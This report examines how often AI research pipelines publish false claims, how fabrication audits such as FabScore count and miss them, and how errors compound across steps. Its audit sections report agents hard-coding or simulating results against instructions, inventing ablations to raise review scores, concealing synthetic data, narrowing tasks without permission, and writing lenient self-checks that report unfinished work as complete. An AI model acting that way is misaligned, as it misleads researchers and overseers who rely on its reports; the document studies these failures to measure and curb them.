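# Tolerable error rates and verification costs in AI-automated research

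## What an automated research pipeline does and where errors enter

An automated research pipeline is a series of AI programs that carries a study from first idea to finished paper with little or no human help. Each step uses the output of earlier ones, with the plan based on the idea, the experiment on the plan, the tables on the experiment and the prose on the tables. Most of the programs are agents, meaning large language models that can also search the web, write files and run code. Many of these pipelines do research on machine learning itself, because experiments in that field usually run entirely on computers.

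Some of what the pipelines report is false, and how much that matters depends on how the errors add up and what it costs to find them. A paper contains dozens of claims (a claim is one checkable statement, such as a number in a table or a sentence about a cited work), and later claims depend on earlier ones. A small error rate per claim could ruin a long piece of work, or do little harm if later steps catch the mistakes. Past some point, finding out which claims are false costs more than producing the work did, or more than the work is worth.

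### From idea to paper

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one pipeline in enough detail to follow a project through it. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) writes papers about AI. Its agents share a workspace that stores every proposal, script, log and result.

A project starts with ideation. A lead agent searches papers and code repositories, a second agent summarises what it finds, a third argues against weak candidate ideas, and a fourth accepts the drafted proposal, rejects it or sends it back. The typical error is false novelty, where the proposal presents an established result as new or names a gap in the literature that does not exist. If proposals repeatedly fail this review, FARS proceeds with the best draft available, so a weak premise can still reach the later stages.

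Planning turns the proposal into an ordered list of tasks: set up the software, run the baselines (existing methods that serve as the comparison), run the main experiments, judge whether the evidence justifies going on, then analyse further. Software checks that the plan has all its fields and keeps the order, but a plan can pass that check and still make no sense. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried four research ideas on their own six-agent pipeline. In one of the plans, a learning system called Dreamer was to train on a fixed set of recorded frames, although Dreamer has to learn from fresh interaction.

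Errors can enter in more ways at the experiment stage than at any other. In FARS, ordinary software outside the model gives the agent one task at a time, a separate agent reviews its plan for each task, and automatic checks confirm that the outputs are complete. But complete outputs can still be wrong. A script that uses the wrong formula for a metric still runs to the end and writes a number, which the paper will then report under that metric's name. A script that cannot find its dataset may generate random mock data and continue. In *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce published physics papers, the agent typically writes plausible simulation code that crashes or fails to converge. Instead of finding the cause, it fills the output files using a simplified formula or a hand-fitted curve, even though the task instructions explicitly forbid hard-coded outputs. *PRBench* partly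 attributes this to early instructions having less influence as a run gets longer.

Trehan and Chopra saw a milder version, which they call implementation drift. Their coding agent, hindered by the computing platform's limits, replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one when 1% of the training steps were complete. The new code could run, but it no longer tested the idea.

The next stage is analysis, which determines what the paper can claim from the results. In FARS, a separate agent links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it before drafting begins. The characteristic error at this stage is misattribution, in which a real number from the system's own files is reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. This is easy to miss because, for example, accuracies from different random seeds look alike. A paper can also report numbers that don't match the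 files at all. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), which presents a method for checking papers against their code, describes a FARS paper that reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the stored results file has 2.2. FARS compares numbers with their source files before it finishes a paper, but it did not catch this error. Relying on summaries can also lead to errors. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, the evaluating agent overlooked clear failures because it relied on report files from the experiment stage instead of examining the raw logs.

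Writing the paper introduces errors that don't come from the experiments. A cited reference may not exist, despite having a plausible title, venue and authors, or it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Reviewer feedback can lead to more fabrication. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much it matters), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Explicitly banning invented data was one remedy, and giving the agent a clear, structured summary of its real results proved particularly important.

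A paper's text can contain errors even when its numbers are accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model, while helping to prepare the paper, reproduced the result tables correctly but misdescribed the purpose of one script. The model also stated, without checking, that the study lacked an instrument. This single incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows why checking the tables alone is not enough.

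Where an error enters affects how far it spreads. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that later stages can amplify early mistakes, especially when the system keeps no record of where its evidence came from. For example, a wrong metric formula spoils every table cell computed with it and every conclusion drawn from the table, whereas an invented reference may spoil only one sentence.

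### Four things "error" can mean

The plainest meaning is a false statement: the claim does not hold of the world, or of the cited work it describes.

A fabrication is a claim that contradicts the data, code or runs said to support it, whether or not there was intent to deceive. Chen and colleagues sort fabrications by where the mismatch first appears: in the input data (mock data under a real dataset's name), in the procedure (a hard-coded success rate where the paper describes a measurement) or in the reported result (a number that doesn't match the log). Not every false claim is a fabrication, since a paper can report its runs faithfully and still be wrong, for instance because test data leaked into training. An invented number can also be close to the truth by luck.

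Authors classify these errors differently, which matters when comparing their counts. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reserve "fabrication" for numbers that no run produced and treat misattribution as a separate failure. Under the broader definition of Chen and colleagues, a number from the wrong run can also count as a fabrication, because it conflicts with the log of the right run. The narrower definition is useful in practice because a search for invented numbers will not find a real number in the wrong place. Tang and colleagues do not count a garbled author name as an integrity violation if the cited paper exists.

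Other claims are unverifiable because the available code, data and logs are not enough to confirm or refute them. The code may be missing or too incomplete to check the claim, or the experiment may take too long to rerun. These claims should be counted separately, as neither true nor false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues advise against counting them as false because human annotators could trace many of the numbers that their automatic checker had failed to certify.

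The fourth kind of failure is a claim that is true and well documented but useless, because everybody already knew it or because the experiment was too slight to bear on anything. A pipeline that made no false claims could therefore still produce no progress. Trehan and Chopra accordingly treat checking for correctness and checking for scientific contribution as separate tasks. Tang and colleagues count a negative result as a contribution when the experiment clearly tested the hypothesis, and such a result can spare others the attempt.

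### What a check can consist of

The easiest check is to read the paper. A reader can notice that the abstract and a table disagree, that a value is impossible, or that a conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. But neither a human nor an automated reviewer can tell an invented ablation study from a real one from the manuscript alone.

Tracing examines the code, logs and bibliography behind a paper without running the code. Parts of it cost almost nothing. *VeriLoop* (2026) includes small programs that scan every script for hand-typed metric values, mock data used when a file is missing, and model selection on the test set. Another program looks up references in public databases. *ScientistOne* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the method section describes the code. For systems that record a source for each claim as they write, it also computes the share of the paper's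 numbers that match an entry in the experimental log. A record linking a claim to the run, file or source that produced it is called the claim's provenance.

Searching the output files for a number's value does not catch misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files too. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also tests whether the words around the number identify the right source, and compares the match with those for nearby decoy values. Even tracing a number perfectly to its source shows only that the recorded work produced it, not that the work was sound.

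Rerunning means executing the code again and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues combine it with tracing: an agent lists the numerical claims, checks what it can by reading the code and logs, and runs experiments only for the rest. This exposes results that the code does not produce, but misses any mistake that the code makes every time. A wrong formula will return the same wrong number on the second run, so somebody has to compare the formula with its description in the paper to notice the error.

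Rerunning an analysis is what the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls reproduction, which means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replication asks the same scientific question again with newly collected data. When a computation does not reproduce, something is usually wrong with the code, data or record, because the results should agree almost exactly. When a study does not replicate, the original may have been wrong, or an unknown source of variation may have affected the second study. The National Academies note that working out which takes further time and resources.

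Formal proof is the most reliable check where it is possible. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by rule, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verifiers as the strongest check, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with a model's own opinion near the bottom. Physical experiments also depend on good measurement. The robotic laboratory A-Lab synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

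None of these checks shows whether a true claim was worth making. To judge that, someone has to know the literature and have a view of what matters in it.

### From The AI Scientist to papers by the hundred

Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues begin their history of it with the Robot Scientist of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. By their account, its successor Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. These systems worked in narrow domains and logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so checking was built into their design. Language-model agents are not confined to narrow domains and mostly lack this built-in check.

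The AI Scientist, released in August 2024 (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), was the first pipeline to run from idea to paper across machine learning. People supplied a starting code template, and the system proposed ideas, edited the template, ran small experiments, wrote the paper and reviewed it. Each paper cost less than $15, and the system could produce hundreds in a week. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind it, followed with a second version that needed no template.

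In 2025 the team submitted three papers from that version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers scored one above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) gives the full account. The result is a milestone, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions against 32% at the main conference, people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the team itself judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

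By then, automated systems were producing papers in much larger numbers. FARS began its public run on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). It released 166 papers from that one deployment, including weak papers and negative results.

### Why checking becomes the scarce resource

An hour of most experts' time costs much more than the fifteen dollars it took to produce such a paper, and a careful check takes longer than an hour. More computing power increases the number of papers but not the number of experts who can check them. Lu and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could overwhelm peer review.

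Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that some of the checking in human science also happens without dedicated effort. Colleagues ask questions in lab meetings, and authors who mislead them lose their reputation. An agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanation of what it did may not match what it did. Records therefore have to replace social pressure as a check, but Ding and colleagues find that developers release code far more readily than the seeds and execution traces that a checker needs.

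Mo uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what science produces and what people can verify, and estimates that it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. It is much easier to accept that the gap will grow than that it will grow by this much, and the figure deserves little weight. The estimate assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete will keep doubling at the same rate and that human checking capacity will stay constant. But task length doesn't measure the number of claims produced, and checking can also be partly automated.

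To ration human attention, Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of the claims with the most at stake. The right sample size depends on how often the claims are false.

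## Measuring how often a claim is false

The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false. To measure it, a team has to decide what counts as one claim, how to find the claims in a paper, how to test each one, and what to do with untestable ones. Teams that decide differently can report very different rates for the same papers.

### What to count

Most audits count numbers, because code or a log file can usually show whether a number is right. FabScore, Chen and colleagues' method for checking papers against their code, counts every cell of a results table, every figure, and every numerical result in the text of the results section. Its extraction agent is instructed to skip captions, settings such as the batch size, and phrases like "significant improvement" without a number. A result that appears in both a table and the text counts once.

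Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a narrower definition. They kept only numbers that had a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, since a single digit will match something in almost any set of files. Even so, 45 of the 256 numbers they later labelled by hand were settings or extraction mistakes. Counting those as correct results would have lowered the error rate without making any paper more accurate.

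A count of numbers also omits claims made in words. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 writing agents whose software recomputes every number from the raw results. Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent, and found the numbers almost always right. The remaining error was overreach, where a sentence covers a wider class of methods than the study tested (all linear classifiers, say, when it tested only logistic regression). A count of numbers omits references too. Tang and colleagues give nonexistent citations as one reason for having human experts review FARS papers and for auditing the same papers against their source files.

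The unit also determines how much one mistake counts. If a wrong formula feeds twenty table cells, FabScore counts twenty false claims, although one repair would fix them all. That suits a reader who might rely on any of the cells. A developer who wants to know how often the pipeline makes mistakes would do better to count the mistakes themselves rather than the false claims they produce.

### FabScore's audit of 144 papers

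FabScore extracts the claims, reads the code and logs, runs experiments for the claims that remain open, and then gives each claim one of six verdicts. One verdict is "verified", and three are for fabrication in the data, the experiment or the reported result. The other two are for claims that can't be verified, either because there is no relevant code or because the code and records are not enough. When a claim fails in several ways, FabScore records only the earliest failure, so the verdict on a claim with a made-up dataset doesn't show any later fault in the experiment or the result.

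In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers that came with code. Thirty came from each of three automated systems: The AI Scientist, FARS, and MLR-Agent (a simpler system from 2025). The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could also contribute. The conference had accepted half of these submissions and rejected the rest.

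FabScore verified half of the 6,978 claims, found 21.2% fabricated and could not decide the remaining 28.8%. The table breaks this down by source. The "decided" column gives the percentage fabricated, excluding the undecided claims.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabricated | Unverifiable | Fabricated, of decided claims | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 43.3% |
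| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 64.1% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 21.2% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues write that MLR-Agent has the highest claim-level rate, which is correct if they are comparing only the three automated systems. Their chart shows a higher rate for the rejected Agents4Science papers, and their reported total of 1,027 fabrications for the conference agrees with the chart. The group with the highest rate of the five is therefore one in which people could take part. Of the 27 accepted papers, 16 also contained a fabrication, and the conference's AI reviewers had missed most of these fabrications.

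FARS did far better than the others, but its 0.4% comes from about five claims in three of 30 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of affected FARS papers runs from about 2% to 27%.

Of the 1,479 fabrications, 1,174 were in the experiment, meaning the code did not do what the paper described. Hard-coded or simulated values accounted for 44.6% of these, wrong formulas for 24.0%, and steps that differed from the description for 18.8%. For example, one Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of episodes in which the system reached its goal, but the evaluation script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise.

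Fabricated data was much rarer, with 99 cases, about two thirds of which used mock data in place of the real dataset. The remaining 206 fabrications were in the reported result. In 85.9% of these, the paper contradicted a log or results file that the system had stored, so reading the files would have caught those cases.

Chen and colleagues think agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. A Claude model sorted the causes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the counts. But the differences between systems fit this explanation. The AI Scientist, which worked from fixed datasets and code templates, fabricated no data. MLR-Agent, which had no templates, based 13.6% of its claims on false data.

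### Precision without recall

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's accusations on 30 of the papers, with two people judging each one. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the method finds, because someone would have had to check every claim in every paper by hand.

One comparison gives an idea of how low recall might be. The 142 confirmed cases came from FabScore running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Chen and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's Codex instead, on the same 30 papers, it reported 337 fabrications and the experts confirmed 270. If at least 270 fabrications exist, Claude Code found at most 53% of them. The bound is rough, since the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it made fewer false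 accusations. That is sensible when the output is an accusation, but it pushes the measured rate down. The standard correction is:

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision ÷ recall

With a measured rate of 21.2%, precision of 0.986 and recall of 0.53, the true rate would be about 40%. Thirty papers are too few to apply that estimate to all 144, but enough to treat 21.2% as a lower bound. A verified claim can also be false for reasons the code does not reveal, which raises the true rate further.

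Checking only the flagged items is common because it takes less work. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), people checked 97 statements that an automated evaluation had marked as major contradictions in AI-written papers and found that 96% were genuine, a figure that also measures precision.

An easy way to estimate recall is to plant errors and count how many the check finds. Nguyen and Bagci changed citations to point to the wrong papers and broadened claims beyond their evidence, and their auditing agents flagged every planted case. But in finished papers, the auditor at first caught only three of the five overreaching sentences that people had found. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a catch rate measured on them may be too high.

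### Newer agents on open problems

FabScore mostly audited papers by models from 2024 and 2025. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer agents on 15 open research problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

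Each agent submitted a paper with its code and logs. A grading agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then checked whether the work was free of fabricated and unverifiable claims (integrity), whether it was complete, and whether the result met the scientist's standard. A submission passed on integrity only if it met every integrity condition.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Of the 21 that passed it, only one was also complete. The agents differed widely on integrity:

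| Agent | Submissions passing integrity (of 15) | Submissions meeting at least 90% of integrity conditions | Share of integrity conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
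| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Even when meeting 90% of the conditions is enough to pass, none of the 90 submissions from the six lowest-ranked agents passes, so these agents did not fail on technicalities.

The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 described unfinished work as complete. Hard-coded results, the largest cause in the FabScore audit, turned up in only two. The mismatches are often small. In one example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who went through the judge's written reasons, a paper reports 400 training epochs but the logs show 320. In another, the paper reports ten random seeds but the agent ran nine. These agents mostly did something close to what they reported. That may reflect better models, but the task instructions also required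 every number to trace to a log.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs by hand to see what had gone wrong and found three recurring behaviours. In 58 runs, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

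Claude Fable 5 used a lenient check in one run. The agent had planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs were complete, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. The agent continued to trust this program in its later reviews.

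Continuing after a missed requirement, however, does not necessarily produce a false claim. In another run, GPT-5.6-Sol detected that its method had missed the scientist's targets, stopped trying to improve it, and reported the shortfall in the paper. The submission did not meet the scientist's standard, but it reported that result accurately.

Generating the submissions took 1,942.81 hours, or about 14 hours each, and grading them took 62.95 hours, or about 28 minutes each. The grading time covers only the machine's work and excludes the scientists' work on the conditions, which included 112 edits to AI-written drafts.

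### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check shows that a paper has a problem but doesn't always identify it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the sentence or table cell around it and the closest matches in the agent's result files, then decided whether the number belonged to the result it was supposed to describe.

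Removing the 45 numbers that were settings or extraction mistakes left 211 results, and the annotators could trace 158 of them. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic, and the other six appeared nowhere in the files.

So 89% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, but the sample deliberately over-represented numbers that an automatic checker had certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each number by *N*/*n*, where *N* is how many numbers of its kind (certified or not) the submission contains and *n* is how many of those they sampled. This lowered the share to 81%. With the same weighting, roughly three in ten of all numbers in the held-out part of the sample lacked proper support.

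The mix-ups can be serious. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its own method. A reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds. Some of the six numbers with no source come from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so they may not be invented.

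Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after a review against the written rules led one of them to change four labels. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first answers and changed a quarter of the labels, always towards "wrong source", so the true share of misattributed numbers may be somewhat higher.

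A misattributed number misleads a reader as badly as an invented one, but it needs a different remedy. In this sample, a search for the value alone accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Better record-keeping would therefore help more than searching for values that appear nowhere in the files or forbidding agents to make numbers up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store results in files under descriptive labels, and that software insert the numbers into the paper directly from those files so that no agent retypes them.

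Some systems already record where their reported numbers come from. In Nguyen and Bagci's system, each number in the text has a few lines of code that recompute it from the raw results, and the software reruns that code after every edit. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents recorded which output file each of 1.92 million published figures came from.

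A number can be fully traceable and still come from unsound work. The 85.5% success rate would have been an example if its script had saved the output. This helps explain why the two audits seem to disagree about the main problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether each number matched the agent's records. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the code behind the records ran the experiment that the paper described, and in most of the fabrications they found, it did not. Fabricated results, which in their audit include numbers from the wrong run, were only 14% of the total.

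### How a rate can mislead

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate several times over. In *Into the Unknown*, the same judgments give an integrity failure rate of 84% when counted by submission and 20% when counted by integrity condition (469 of 2,376). Pooling claims across papers also affects the rate, because it gives long papers more weight. In FabScore's pooled rate of 21.2%, the Agents4Science papers supply 55% of the claims but are 38% of the papers. Giving each of the five sources equal weight raises the rate to 26%.

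The rate of false claims can also be measured on situations that rarely come up. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, where the right response was to stop and explain why. In one task the data file had nine column headings and no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows from it, described the vibration and temperature of machines that did not exist, and issued a maintenance schedule for them.

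Human graders found problems in 34.2% of the 231 runs. That includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct, and the rate of outright misconduct was 15.6%. It ranged from one task in 33 for Claude to 12 in 33 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. Neither percentage is the rate at which agents fabricate in ordinary research. If fabrication happens only when an agent reaches a dead end, the ordinary rate would be:

P(fabrication) = P(dead end) × P(fabrication, given a dead end)

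The benchmark measures only the last factor, which depends on the agent's instructions and on what counts as misconduct. Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks under two prompts, one of which forbade the agent to stop or report failure. Agents produced synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with that prohibition and in 35 of 63 without it. Removing the prohibition reduced the number of runs in which they concealed the synthetic data from 13 (20.6%) to 2 (3.2%). An auditor would therefore see a substantial difference between the prompts only by counting undisclosed fabrication rather than all synthetic data.

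The error rate depends even more on how an audit counts claims it cannot verify. FabScore found 11.7% of claims fabricated in the accepted Agents4Science papers, lower than The AI Scientist's 13.9%, but left 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers undecided. If the undecided claims resembled the decided ones, the rate would be 37.1%, and if all of them were fabricated, it would be 80.2%. Counting unverifiable claims as harmless would also make it easy to improve a score by leaving out the code. An audit should therefore report the share of undecided claims next to the error rate and give the range of possible rates.

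Rates also go out of date. The AI Scientist papers in the FabScore audit came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their rate has little bearing on a pipeline built on GPT-6-Astra. Newer models are not always better, either. Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity conditions in *Into the Unknown* than Claude Opus 4.8 did, though Claude Opus 5.5 met far more than either. Rates also depend on the task and the pipeline. FARS chooses its own projects, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* had to attempt problems that proved too hard for them, and they were judged on much more than whether their numbers matched their code. The low FARS rate is therefore not evidence that FARS is more reliable than GPT-6-Astra.

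The choice of judge also affects the result. In a consistency test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. GPT-6-Astra, the official judge, was also the best-scoring agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it also ranked the OpenAI agents first, but it passed 12 submissions on integrity, compared with 6 for the official judge. They did not settle the disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which judge is closer to a human expert.

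## Working out how errors carry from step to step

A claim-level error rate measures the share of individual claims that are false, but a study's conclusion depends on many claims. If 1% of claims are false, a conclusion that needs ten true claims is fairly safe, while one that needs 200 is probably wrong. This assumes that errors occur at random and nobody corrects them, and neither assumption holds well for AI research.

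### The product rule

Suppose a conclusion depends on *n* steps and each step is wrong with probability *p*. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes mistakes elsewhere no more or less likely, and that no later step repairs a mistake. The first step is right with probability 1 − *p*, the first two are both right with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and each further step multiplies the result by 1 − *p* again:

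P(all *n* steps right) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.004% |

For small *p*, the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of errors. A pipeline that doubles the length of its chains must therefore halve its error rate per step to stay as reliable.

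*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same equation for length. A chain that has to succeed with probability *s* can have at most about ln(*s*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) steps. The chance of a flawless chain falls below one half at 69 steps if the error rate per step is 1%, and at 693 steps if it is 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible chain about ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

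In research it is often unclear what *n* should be. A FARS paper has about 45 numerical claims, but its main conclusion may depend on only a few of them, so a wrong number in a side table may not affect it. The conclusion can also depend on steps that a count of numerical claims misses, such as the choice of a fair baseline. So *n* is the number of steps that a particular conclusion depends on, and somebody has to read the paper to work it out.

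### Errors come in clusters

For fabrications in a paper, *n* is easy to count because it is the number of claims. If each claim independently has probability *p* of being fabricated, a share 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of papers should contain at least one fabrication. The table compares that prediction with Chen and colleagues' FabScore results for 144 papers.

| Source | Claims per paper | Claims fabricated | Papers affected (predicted) | Papers affected (found) | Fabrications per affected paper |
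|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 45 | 0.4% | 17% | 10% | 2 |
| The AI Scientist | 42 | 13.9% | 99.8% | 43% | 14 |
| MLR-Agent | 18 | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 50% | 18 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | 11.7% | over 99.9% | 59% | 18 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | 53.6% | over 99.9% | 81% | 34 |

The FARS result is compatible with the rule. The rule predicts five affected papers out of 30, and the audit found three. If the rule were correct, chance would produce three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The rule fails badly for the other sources. It predicts a fabrication in nearly every AI Scientist paper, but FabScore detected none in more than half of them.

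Claims within a paper share causes of error, such as a wrong formula behind a whole table. Errors in The AI Scientist's papers occur as if each paper had about four independent chances to go wrong instead of 42. In MLR-Agent's papers, they occur as if each paper had only one, so a paper tends to be either clean or fabricated almost throughout.

Papers also differ in how error-prone they are, because some ideas are harder to implement and some models are weaker. This variation alone makes the product rule inaccurate. Suppose half of all papers have a per-claim error rate of zero and the other half 2%. The average is 1%, so for papers of 200 claims the product rule would predict that 13% have no errors. The actual share would be 51%, nearly all of it from the half with a zero error rate.

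Fabrications are probably less clustered than FabScore's results suggest, because it may have missed some in the papers it passed. But for the prediction for The AI Scientist to hold, nearly all of those papers would have to contain a fabrication that FabScore missed.

When errors cluster, more papers are free of them than if errors were independent, but the bad papers contain more of them. This helps a lot if someone needs a whole paper to be sound and can tell which papers are bad. It doesn't help someone who picks a single claim at random from The AI Scientist's output, because the chance of picking a fabrication is still 13.9% however the fabrications are distributed.

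Telling them apart is also easier when errors cluster, so a better pipeline can be harder to audit by sampling. In an affected AI Scientist paper, about a third of the claims are fabricated, so a careful test of five random claims would expose at least one fabrication about 87% of the time. In a FARS paper with two fabrications among 45 claims, the same test would do so only 21% of the time.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model" but notes that failures cluster at particular stages of a run. It concludes that runs tend to end either fine or badly derailed, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

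### Kosmos and the step from results to interpretation

The FabScore data show how many claims fail, but not whether a claim that builds on others fails more often. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that analyses scientific datasets, provides some evidence on this. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches by separate agents, which share their findings through a structured summary called a world model. Kosmos then writes reports that cite code or a publication for every statement.

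Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. Their checks supported 79.4% of the statements overall: 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and 57.9% of the syntheses, which interpret the two together.

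If a synthesis needs one correct analysis and one correct literature statement, and their errors are independent, both will be right with probability 0.855 × 0.821 = 0.70. The observed rate for correct syntheses is 0.58. On these assumptions, combining the findings adds error, and the combining step is right about 0.58 ÷ 0.70 = 82% of the time.

The assumption matters a lot, though. If a typical synthesis rests on two analyses and one literature statement, the product is 0.60, and errors in those inputs would account for nearly all the synthesis errors, leaving almost none to the combining step. The sample is also small. The percentages match 47 of 55 analyses, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 syntheses, and the 95% confidence interval for 11 of 19 runs from about 36% to 77%. If the true rate were 70%, a sample of 19 would still have 11 or fewer correct syntheses about 18% of the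 time.

Feedback on Kosmos gives a better reason than the arithmetic to think that synthesis is a weak point. Evaluators told Mitchener and colleagues that the system tends to make excessively strong claims, and the team suspects that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. A correct analysis can still lead to an overstated claim, as Nguyen and Bagci found in otherwise accurate papers.

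A Kosmos write-up of one discovery contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and if errors were independent, only about one write-up in 300 would have no errors. The five errors needn't be serious if they are all in side remarks, but the percentage of supported statements doesn't show whether they are, because it gives every statement the same weight.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an independent audit, instead evaluated whole hypotheses. It tested three from Kosmos in radiation biology by checking whether randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos had picked.

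- The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was weakly negative (−0.40), and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false.
- The second named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and the audit counted it as a well-supported discovery.
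- The third was a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. It ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did, but the size of its effect was ordinary. The verdict was uncertain.

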